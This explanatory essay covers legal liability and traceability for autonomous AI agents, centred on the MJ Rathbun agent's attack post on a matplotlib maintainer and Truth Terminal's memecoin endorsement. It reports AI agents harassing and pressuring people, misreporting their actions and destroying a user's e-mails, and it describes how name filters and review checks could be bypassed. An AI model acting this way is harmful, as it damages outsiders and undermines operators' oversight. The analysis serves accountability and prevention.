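Suppose an operator takes three minutes to read a draft, one post in 50 attacks someone, and the victim of an attack loses 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes. The expected harm per post is 1,200 / 50 = 24 minutes, so the operator should read the drafts. If only one post in 1,000 is an attack, the expected harm falls to 1.2 minutes, and reading every draft takes more time than it saves. The operator could instead tell the program to hold back for review only posts that name a person. If one post in ten does, reviewing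 them takes an average of 0.3 minutes per post, which is again less than the expected harm.

The calculation leaves out insult and lasting damage to reputation, and including them would strengthen the case for checking. It also shows why "nobody could read it all" is a weak excuse when a program can pick out the risky drafts.

MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its dealings with people and, when it brought comments to the operator, to reply without asking. The operator could easily have held posts about named people for review. In the operator's favour, the agent's file contained a rule against being an asshole, and nobody had reported an agent attacking a maintainer before. If the post had contained a clearly defamatory falsehood, a jury could reasonably have found for or against the operator.

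That uncertainty should shrink as warnings accumulate. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne (2026) notes that leaders of AI companies have publicly said that even sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions, and that agents may harm outsiders. An operator who sets up an unsupervised agent after such statements can't easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable. The same statements could help an operator whose safeguards failed.

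Fault is easiest to establish once the operator knows what the agent has done. A traditional rule of American libel law makes people liable if they deliberately and unreasonably fail to remove a defamatory statement they know is displayed on property they control. Judges developed the rule for things like writing on a tavern's toilet wall, and how far it extends to websites is unsettled. It fits Dana well, because she got the restaurant owner's letter, could have deleted the review in a minute, and found it funny. The rule would also fit an operator who left a defamatory post up for six days.

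### What have courts decided about AI and libel?

The main American cases so far mostly concern chatbots and search summaries, where a company's software gives false answers to people's questions. None concerns an agent that published a post through its own account.

In the best-known ruling, on 19 May 2025, a Georgia court decided for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that a statement is defamatory in Georgia only if readers could have "reasonably understood" it as describing actual facts. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, had seen it invent things before, and established within an hour and a half that the story was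 untrue.

The judge also found no fault. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasoning that a publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake", because such a rule would impose liability without fault. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. Goldman, a law professor, thought the suit so weak that little could be learned from it.

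The court's reasoning about the reader applies poorly to agents. Riehl had put his question to a chatbot and knew what was answering, whereas someone who follows a link to an angry blog post may not know that an agent wrote it. MJ Rathbun's website did disclose that it was an agent, which would help its operator a little, but a quarter of the commenters Shambaugh saw still took the agent's side. The court's reasoning about fault is easier to apply. A victim would need to show what a careful operator does, because it would not be enough to show that the operator knew models can invent things. Hobbyists have no settled standards yet, though OpenClaw's default advice to be careful with public acts would be a natural place to start.

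More recent plaintiffs have got further. In Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over answers that falsely linked him to serious crimes. *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026. Google relied on *Walters* and on its warnings to users. Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled in *Walters* after collecting evidence, and that nobody could yet tell which users had seen which warnings. She also noted that Delaware plaintiffs need not show that any reader believed the statement.

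Starbuck's evidence that other people had seen the answers came partly from the output of Google's AI, which stated that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system that he accused of constant falsehoods. Adams accepted the number for now, because Delaware judges at this stage ask only whether the alleged facts are conceivable. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice "sensational" and asks in his title what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". Victims of agents will face the same problem, since an agent's own account is often the only record they can see. Lobstar Wilde misreported the size of its intended gift, so a court should see the logs before relying on an agent's confession.

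James Keene's suit against Google bears more directly on operators who leave a statement up. Keene served 17 months in prison for a marijuana-related offence, but Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving life for murdering three women. *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*, in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, reports that he warned Google repeatedly and that the statements stayed up for at least two months. On 14 September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois accepted two of Google's arguments for dismissal, rejected two others, and let Keene amend his complaint. The amended complaint, described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), alleges that false statements continued into late September 2026. Keene's claims remain allegations, but a company that ignored such warnings could hardly say it didn't know about the statements,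 and neither could an agent's operator.

Other plaintiffs claim the kind of harm that Walters lacked. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, which says customers left after seeing a false AI-generated claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* (2026) describes the case of a Utah man who says he lost clients and contracts because Google's AI Overview contained fabricated accusations of sexual offences against him. He claims the accusations appeared nowhere else, so Google could not blame another website for them.

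The suit by the University of Tennessee's head track coach, Duane Ross, is different because he accuses a named person. The Volokh Conspiracy's *U Tennessee Track & Field Head Coach Seeks Preliminary Injunction* (2026) summarises his complaint, which alleges that a former recruiting coordinator published songs attacking him, along with AI-made videos and doctored photographs. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) covered what is apparently the same suit in November. If Ross's allegations are true, a person decided to make and post the material and used AI as a production tool, so the case decides nothing about autonomous publication.

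Ross's case shows how hard it is to get a court to block someone's statements in advance. On 22 July, a magistrate judge recommended refusing Ross's request for an order against further statements, because the First Amendment weighs strongly against banning speech before a court has found it unlawful. Someone harmed by an agent's posts may care more about stopping the next one than about money, and could face the same obstacle.

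Courts outside America disagree about who is making the statement when an AI gives an answer. In Germany, a Munich court held in May 2026 that Google's AI Overviews were "independent, new, and substantive statements", according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. A court in Aachen followed that ruling in September, after Google's AI had wrongly linked a doctor to another man's criminal proceedings. In a trademark dispute, a Berlin court instead treated an overview as a new format for search results. That overview had repeated other sites accurately, though, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. In England, Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, says that one of the hardest questions courts still face is who publishes an AI-generated statement.

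### Who answers for a coin that a bot endorsed?

Buyers of GOAT lost money, and defamation law does not cover that loss. Securities law might, because it requires sellers of investments to register them and disclose the risks. American courts treat an arrangement as an investment contract, one kind of security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

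On 27 February 2025, four months after GOAT's launch, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published their view that a typical memecoin doesn't meet this test. They compared such coins to collectibles. Buyers' money isn't pooled to build a business, and the price depends on speculation and market mood, not on managers' work. On this view, sellers don't have to register the coins, and federal securities law doesn't protect buyers.

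The statement expresses the view of the SEC's staff and doesn't bind courts, and it doesn't cover a product labeled a memecoin just to escape the rules. A GOAT buyer could argue that the coin's price depended on the continuing efforts of one account. That argument would probably fail, because neither the bot nor Ayrey had promised buyers any work on the coin.

If a memecoin isn't a security, the SEC's rule on paid promotion doesn't apply either. That rule requires promoters of a security to disclose what the issuer paid them. In 2022, Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle SEC charges that she had broken it while promoting a crypto token. Ordinary fraud law still applies to memecoins, as the staff statement points out. The sale of the Infinite Backrooms token by whoever took over Ayrey's X account is a clear example of fraud, since buyers paid because of a lie about who was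 behind it.

The FTC's ban on deceptive business practices also applies. The agency's endorsement guides call for disclosure of any connection between an endorser and the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that would affect how much people trust the endorsement. Since 2023, the guides have covered endorsers that only appear to be individuals, so they apply to invented characters too.

Truth Terminal's post of 11 October 2024 still fits these rules badly. An anonymous stranger had made the coin, and there is no evidence that this person had any agreement with Ayrey. The 1.9 million GOAT reached the bot's wallet the next day, as a gift. The statement "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" also makes no claim about the coin that could be false. The rules would apply more clearly to a later post if a coin's backers had sent the bot tokens in the hope of that mention, particularly if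 a person who knew about the gift approved the post.

The story implied that a machine had picked the coin without anyone choosing its posts, and this was the claim most likely to have misled buyers. It would be fraud only if somebody spread the story knowing it was false and intending to profit. Ayrey had said in July that he approved the posts, and in October he disclosed his holdings. Nothing on the public record suggests that he meant to deceive anyone, although one of his later remarks could have confused people.

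Ayrey also saw the bot's drafts before they were posted. He promised not to trade on them, but a less scrupulous keeper might buy a coin an hour before letting the bot praise it. The closest precedent is the prosecution of Nathaniel Chastain, who worked for the online marketplace OpenSea and bought digital collectibles shortly before they appeared on its home page. A jury convicted him of wire fraud in 2023, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2025 because the jurors could have convicted him without finding that the information was valuable property of OpenSea. A keeper who trades on his own bot's drafts takes information from nobody, so that theory of fraud would be even harder to apply. A prosecutor would probably have to show that the post itself deceived buyers.

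How much the person running an agent decides also matters when the agent promotes a token. If he picks a draft that praises a coin he owns, he is promoting his own property through the agent, and ordinary rules on deception can apply to him. If he approves nothing and traders do the prompting, he may profit just as much without having made any claim to anyone.

### Is "it acted by itself" a defence?

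Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI autonomously caused the harm. The ban, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Those three verbs cover model providers, developers of agent software, people who rewrite that software, and operators.

The law still allows defendants to present other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and to show that somebody else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted".

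In a Californian court, Dana couldn't defend herself solely by saying that the agent had added the dirty kitchen by itself. She could still use much of the same evidence to argue that she had no reason to expect invented facts, or that she had taken reasonable care. If the agent had broken a clear rule against publishing anything without her approval, its independence would help to show that she had been careful.

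The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the ban might lead judges to exclude any evidence about how an automated system behaved, even where it bore on causation or on other people's fault. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which evidence defendants could still present, so the final text largely resolves that objection.

AB 316 may change few verdicts. In its analysis, the California Senate Rules Committee acknowledged that there were no examples of defendants using the defence successfully, and described the bill as ruling it out in advance. The law also creates no new right to sue, and a plaintiff still has to prove every element of a claim, including falsity and fault for libel. It would not have helped Shambaugh with the problem that most of the post was opinion.

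Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, the act would expose those who build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. The bill appears not to cover an attack like MJ Rathbun's blog post, which involved no hacking.

### Does the EU's new product law help?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it took all reasonable care. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where proof would be excessively difficult. This could help a victim who can't examine how an agent works.

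But Article 6 limits the kinds of damage that count. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover injury to reputation. Under the directive's preamble, pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any injury or damaged property, doesn't by itself trigger liability.

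So neither an insulted maintainer nor a GOAT buyer could claim under the directive for a damaged reputation or a falling price. A maintainer who became clinically depressed after an agent's campaign might have a claim if they could show that a defect in the software caused the illness. The directive fits a case like Summer Yue's better, because it covers damage to data, which includes the destruction of someone's private e-mails by an agent sold commercially.

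Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Under the preamble, software from a non-profit organisation normally counts as non-commercial unless the organisation supplies it in the course of a business. Software from OpenClaw's foundation would therefore probably be exempt, while OpenAI's dots, which the company sells by subscription, probably would not be. A company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is also responsible for defects in that software.

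The directive is aimed at manufacturers and is little use against an ordinary operator. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault against people who use AI as well as manufacturers, but the European Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw it. Victims in Europe must still rely on national law if their reputation is harmed.

### Should operators pay even without fault?

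Jonas (2026), in *The Accountability Gap*, a blog post about MJ Rathbun, argues for strict liability, under which operators would be liable for defamation by their agents regardless of intent. He compares the operator to someone who lets a dog loose in a crowded park and, when it bites someone, says it was a social experiment. He also warns that a person could launch dozens of aggressive agents, expecting some of them to attack, and truthfully say that they hadn't ordered any of the attacks.

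The strongest reason for strict liability is that the operator chooses the risk and has the evidence. Shambaugh had no say in whether the agent ran, and he can't see its logs. Under a negligence rule, he would have to prove what a stranger did on a private computer. Under strict liability he wouldn't, and operators would no longer gain an advantage by not monitoring their agents.

Jonas's case of the deliberate swarm exposes less of a gap in the law than he suggests. Tort law generally treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain, so someone who launches enough hostile agents, knowing that harm is practically certain, is more than careless. Proving what they knew would be difficult.

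His comparison with dogs also supports a milder rule than the one he wants. Many American states make owners pay for any bite, but under the older common law, an owner was strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that that particular dog was dangerous. Under that older rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would be excused for the first attack but fully answerable for anything similar in the six days afterwards.

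Under strict liability, an operator whose agent harms nobody owes nothing, so Ben Welsh would pay nothing for Kip's repair to a settings page. The usual objection is that strict liability would fall on harmless experiments, but it would affect harmless hobbyists only through the risk that they are wrong about their agents. If one agent in 1,000 causes $20,000 of damage, the expected liability is $20 per agent. If one in ten does, it is $2,000, and most hobbyists would probably stop, which might be the right outcome at that rate of damage.

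The objection is stronger when it rests on legal costs. Defending against even a hopeless suit can cost far more than $20, and a company that disliked an agent's accurate review of its product could threaten to sue the operator. Many operators also couldn't pay a large award, so victims would sometimes win a judgment and collect nothing. The panel that Keith covered discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modeled on an American law for nuclear accidents. Insurance for a blogging agent would have to be much cheaper and simpler to be worth having.

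The US Constitution is a more serious obstacle to strict liability for libel. Under *Gertz*, states cannot impose liability for defamation without fault, at least where the speech concerns a public matter. An operator might argue that having to pay for every false post would also discourage lawful speech. It is an open question whether the same protection extends to text that no person wrote, read or chose, and supporters of strict liability would first have to show that it does not.

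England has had something close to the stricter rule for over a century. In 1910, the barrister Artemus Jones won damages from a newspaper that had used his name for a character its writer believed to be fictional. English law still doesn't generally require proof that a publisher was careless about the truth, though it has several defences. For statements published since the start of 2014, a claimant has also had to show serious harm to their reputation. That requirement protects operators whose agents are merely rude, and Shambaugh would probably have struggled to meet it.

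A workable compromise would set the burden of proof according to what operators let their agents do. An operator whose agent publishes claims about named private people without review could have to prove that they took care. If the agent only proposes code, or the operator approves each post about a person, the ordinary rule would still apply, and the victim would have to prove that the operator was careless. This would leave harmless experiments largely alone and give operators like MJ Rathbun's a reason to keep their logs.

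## Can an agent be traced to a person and stopped?

Legal responsibility is of little use to a victim who can't find the operator. Shambaugh called the agent that attacked him "untraceable", and neither he nor anyone following the story could trace it. But GitHub and the model providers each probably had records that could have led to a person.

### Why nobody could name the operator

The public could trace the agent only as far as its GitHub account, crabby-rathbun. GitHub's terms of service that took effect on 27 April 2026 require a valid e-mail address to open a free personal account, but not a real name. The rule was no stricter in February. Anyone can get an e-mail address without proving who they are, so the account showed visitors only what the agent or its operator had chosen to put there.

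OpenClaw couldn't be used to trace the operator either, because nobody has to register an agent that runs on their own machine. MJ Rathbun ran on a virtual machine, which could have been on a computer in the operator's home or on a rented server. A hosting company has its customers' payment details and can switch a server off. For a home computer, the only company in a similar position is the internet provider, which knows who the customer is but has little reason to look at what the computer is doing.

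The operator regularly switched between model providers, which probably kept any one company from seeing all of the agent's activity, but a single post was easier to trace. Each call includes the whole context, so the company whose model wrote the attack probably received Shambaugh's closing comment and the agent's research on him in the same request. It would normally have had a paying customer's details too. An employee could have found that customer quickly by searching the company's recent output for a distinctive sentence from the post.

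But nobody outside knew which company to ask. Providers often delete such records within weeks, and no provider has them if the model runs on the operator's own computer. The AI Incident Database's *matplotlib* page lists both the operator and the model as unidentified.

A court could have ordered the release of some of these records. In America, a victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to make GitHub hand over the account's e-mail address and the IP addresses it connected from. A second order can make the internet provider identify the subscriber who was using an address. The account was active for 59 hours in a row, so there was plenty of traffic to log, but the operator could have prevented it from being traced by routing it through a privacy service.

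Many American courts require evidence that a claim could succeed before they will order an anonymous speaker identified, because people have a right to speak anonymously. The best-known version of this test comes from a New Jersey appeals court's decision in *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001). Most of the attack on Shambaugh was opinion, so a libel suit might well have failed at this stage, leaving him without the operator's name or any damages.

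Truth Terminal's followers knew that Ayrey ran the bot and could complain to him directly. People still lost money on GOAT, so knowing who runs an agent doesn't guarantee that complaints will come in time or achieve much.

### Six more days

After the attack, Shambaugh asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether MJ Rathbun was theirs, and he offered to let the owner stay anonymous. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that nobody had claimed the agent and that it was still working on GitHub.

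The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive. One of the agent's last posts was titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", which suggests that somebody had told it that it would be shut down.

Nobody traced the operator, and the agent stopped because the operator agreed to stop it after a week of bad publicity. An operator who didn't see the coverage, or who enjoyed the attention, could have kept the agent running for months.

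A silent account also doesn't prove that the agent is gone. An OpenClaw agent is mostly a folder of text files plus access to a model. The operator could copy the folder, change the agent's name and restart it under another account the same afternoon. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders couldn't easily tell if it had.

Shambaugh also asked GitHub's staff not to delete the account. Deleting it could have destroyed much of the public record of the case, including the activity data he had used to argue that an agent was at work. But the files for the agent's website were in a repository under the same account, so preserving the whole account also preserved the attack. GitHub has since allowed project administrators to archive a pull request, which closes and locks it and hides it from the public without destroying it, but they can't do this to someone else's blog.

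### Who can see what, and who can stop it?

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Messages, schedule, files, and every draft if they look | The whole agent |
| Model provider | Text going to and from its own models, and the customer's account | Calls to its own models |
| GitHub or X | Public posts, contact details, login records | The account on its own site |
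| Developers of OpenClaw | Little or nothing about a particular agent | Nothing already running, though they can change the default for new agents |

Only the operator can stop everything. In a comment defending its operator, MJ Rathbun asked what anyone can do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". The operator can end the program, delete the scheduled jobs and cancel the access keys, none of which requires the model to cooperate.

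Everyone else can cut off only part of what an agent relies on. If one model provider had cut off MJ Rathbun's operator, the agent could have continued with another company's model. If GitHub had suspended the account, the operator could have moved the blog elsewhere, as Tom moved its complaints to a blog and Moltbook after Wikipedia blocked it. A suspension would still have helped, because the agent's job was to contribute to projects on GitHub.

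### GitHub's and X's own rules

GitHub allows agents under its rules on "machine accounts". A human must create the account, accept the terms for it and take responsibility for its actions, but GitHub does not need to know who that person is. Several people may direct the account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible". Each person may have one free machine account besides a free personal one. An agent that registers itself breaks these rules, but if MJ Rathbun's operator opened the account by hand and had no other machine account, the account was probably allowed.

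X asks for more. Since at least October 2025, it has required a verified phone number from anyone who subscribes to its API, the interface through which programs use the site (X, 2025). According to X's *Developer Agreement* pages, a bot must carry an "Automated" label, state in its profile who operates it, and link to an account that a human manages. These requirements come close to the traceability Shambaugh wanted. However, X's *About automated account labels* attributes the label requirement to the automation rules, but the April 2026 version of those rules doesn't mention it.

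X's *Automation rules* (2026) require X's prior written approval for any bot that uses AI to write replies. They also ban automated harassment and unsolicited automated replies. X enforces part of this through its API. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) reports that a program can now reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted it. Since 9 October, X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) have made users responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf.

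These rules would have done little to prevent the GOAT endorsement. X permits automated posts for entertainment, and the traders who tagged Truth Terminal had invited its replies. If Ayrey had copied chosen drafts into X by hand, the restrictions on automated replies might not have applied. The label would have misled readers, because X says it means an account is "not human-run", and Ayrey seems to have chosen most of the posts.

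### What GitHub and the projects changed

On 13 February 2026, two days after the attack, GitHub began to let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who have permission to change the code. Maintainers had asked for such a switch for years, so it may not have been a reaction to MJ Rathbun, despite the timing. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) describes the controls that followed, including a June limit on how many pull requests an outsider may have open in one project. An agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit. OpenClaw's own maintainers, who had had to build bots to fight the spam they received, welcomed the limit.

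GitHub introduced these controls because of the volume of pull requests. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month, but a person still takes about as long to review one. A per-project limit doesn't restrict an agent that sends one request to each of a hundred projects, and GitHub is still exploring controls that would.

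MJ Rathbun needed only one open pull request at matplotlib, so a limit wouldn't have kept it out. Accepting pull requests only from collaborators would have blocked it, but also the beginner Shambaugh had reserved the task for. Even then, outsiders can comment on existing pull requests, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). None of these settings affects what an agent publishes on its blog.

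One critic of the February switch wanted GitHub to detect agents and let projects block only those. Detection at this scale would produce many mistakes. If people wrote 60 million of the 90 million monthly requests, and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of those 60 million, it would label 600,000 human requests a month as machine-written.

Projects had also begun to tighten their policies before the attack. *OSS Is Going Just Great* records that in January the compiler project LLVM required a human in the loop, and the drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing every outside pull request. In February, the developer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system in which newcomers need someone to vouch for them. This makes it harder for an unknown agent to get in, but also for a person who knows nobody.

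After the attack, Golin (2026) proposed that NuttX, an operating system for small devices, adopt matplotlib's AI policy almost word for word. The policy forbade submissions by agents and let the project ban offenders and report them to GitHub. Another contributor objected that someone with weak English might write the code and reasonably let an agent prepare and submit the pull request. Golin accepted AI help with the wording but not automatic submission, because no person would be involved in that step.

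NumPy came to the same view, and its *AI Policy* bars agents from submitting pull requests on their own and requires a person to check the code and submit it. Contributors must also state which AI tools they used, how, and for which parts. The core Python project welcomes thoughtful work with AI but not "unreviewed AI output", according to its *Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython*.

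*Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI* is stricter and would bar first-time contributors from using AI to write code. One participant cited the milder policy of mypy, a tool that checks Python code. That policy discourages newcomers from using language models so that they learn the code themselves.

*The AI agent that bit back*, a post from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes matplotlib's rule as requiring a human contact who can take responsibility, but that contact can be just a username. MJ Rathbun's operator could have read the nine changed lines, submitted them and remained anonymous.

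AutoGPT, a project that builds agents, tests whether contributors are human by having them sign a licence agreement in a web browser on a separate site. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* recommends this as a "human detector" because agents are bad at it today. OpenClaw agents can already control a browser, so the test may not work for long.

OpenClaw reworded its default caution about public acts. The change took little effort and applies even to people who never think about settings, but an operator can delete the new version as easily as the earlier one.

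### An identifier tied to a person

Shambaugh called for rules requiring agents to be identified and linked to their owners, and for websites to have a duty to enforce those rules. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) had already proposed "identity binding", which links an agent or its acts to a person or company that the law can hold responsible.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extends the protocols for logging in to one site with an account from another. The system issues digitally signed tokens, short records that a website can check for forgery. One identifies the user, another the agent, and a third sets out what the user has allowed the agent to do.

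Suppose GitHub had required something like this in February. MJ Rathbun's operator proves their identity to a bank, which keeps the name and issues a token that carries a number instead of the name. The operator then permits the agent to submit code, comment and publish a blog until 1 March. GitHub checks the tokens and shows other users that the account belongs to an agent with a verified operator, but not who the operator is.

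Shambaugh would have found the post on Wednesday morning and reported it. GitHub would have passed the complaint to the operator through the bank and suspended the agent's permission if nobody replied within a day. The agent could then have stopped on Thursday instead of the following Tuesday. If Shambaugh had later persuaded a court to order disclosure, the bank would have had a name to provide.

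The post would still have gone up, because the check establishes who is behind an account, not whether a post is fair. The deadline might not have helped, since the operator already knew about the bad reception from the agent's messages and could have replied to GitHub and left the agent running. An identifier was most likely to help before the attack, because an operator who knew a court could find them might have been less willing to type "you respond, dont ask me". How many operators would behave differently is unknown.

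Evasion is a serious problem because an operator who wants to harass someone can run a model at home, open an ordinary account and never mention an agent. One of Shambaugh's commenters, Miss Kitty, says a stalker used 300 bots to harass her until she deleted a social media page. If her account is accurate, the stalker is unlikely to have registered the bots.

How much registration helps victims depends on how many attacks are deliberate. Suppose agents attack someone 20 times in a year, 15 times through an operator's carelessness and 5 times on purpose. If nine in ten careless operators register and no malicious ones do, victims can trace 13 or 14 of the 20 attacks. If 15 attacks are deliberate and 5 are careless, they can trace only 4 or 5. MJ Rathbun's operator seems careless rather than malicious, since the agent's website identified it as an agent.

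Websites could try to make agents easier to trace by requiring proof that a person is behind every account. That would take anonymity away from people who have never used an agent, including critics of governments and employees who report wrongdoing. Letting people use pseudonyms while a bank or another company keeps their real names would give some protection, but a thief could steal the list of names, and a government could demand it. These harms seem too great to justify catching a few more agents.

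Registration would burden honest operators in smaller ways. Kip's operator already gives his name, so he would lose little beyond the time it takes to register. A teenager without the right documents, or a programmer in a country that no issuer serves, might be unable to run a harmless agent. A commenter called Borgquite suggested charging agents about $100 in bitcoin per pull request instead. That would preserve anonymity and discourage spam, but it would not deter a well-funded harasser, and Kip's repair to a settings page would hardly have been worth the fee.

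### Approval before naming someone

A simpler precaution is to hold an agent's posts about named people until its operator approves them. This requires no identity check or cooperation between websites, and the earlier negligence calculation also supported it.

The check has to be outside the agent's reach. MJ Rathbun published through the command line, so a rule attached to one "publish" button would have left it other ways to upload a file. A safer design keeps the blog's access key in a separate program, which searches each of the agent's drafts for personal names and usernames. The program publishes drafts that contain none immediately and sends the rest to the operator's phone.

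Shambaugh's name was in the title of the attack, so even a crude filter would have caught it. The operator could have read the 1,100-word post in about five minutes. If the operator had been asleep, the post would have waited until morning. By then the agent might have moved on to other projects, and the operator could have deleted the draft without Shambaugh ever hearing of it.

GitHub (2026) introduced a similar arrangement for some automated work in July. Agents that label, assign or close issues can now suggest changes for a person to accept or decline. The agent also rates its own confidence, and changes it rates "high" take effect without approval. That is sensible for labels, which anyone can correct, but it would be a bad rule for accusations. MJ Rathbun called Shambaugh's motive "insecurity, plain and simple", so it might well have rated that post "high" and published it without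 review.

Dania Durnas, a writer at the security company Aikido whom Shambaugh quotes, argues that OpenClaw is "only useful when it's dangerous" and that a safe version is just ChatGPT with extra steps. This is a fair objection to requiring approval for every action, but a much weaker one to requiring it only for posts about people. Under that narrower rule, MJ Rathbun could still have repaired code unsupervised.

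A filter that checks for names would miss some attacks, because an agent can write "the maintainer who closed my request" and add a link. The filter should therefore also catch links to a person's comments or profile. Private pressure is harder to catch, because the messages may be addressed to someone without being about them. In AISI's test, for example, the agent used invented users to press a maintainer to accept its code. Holding back every message to a person would stop most ordinary work on GitHub.

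An operator can also approve everything unread, but the separate program would record the time of each approval. If the operator had approved the attack by tapping on a phone before it was posted, they could not say that they "did not review the blog post" without admitting that they had approved it unread.
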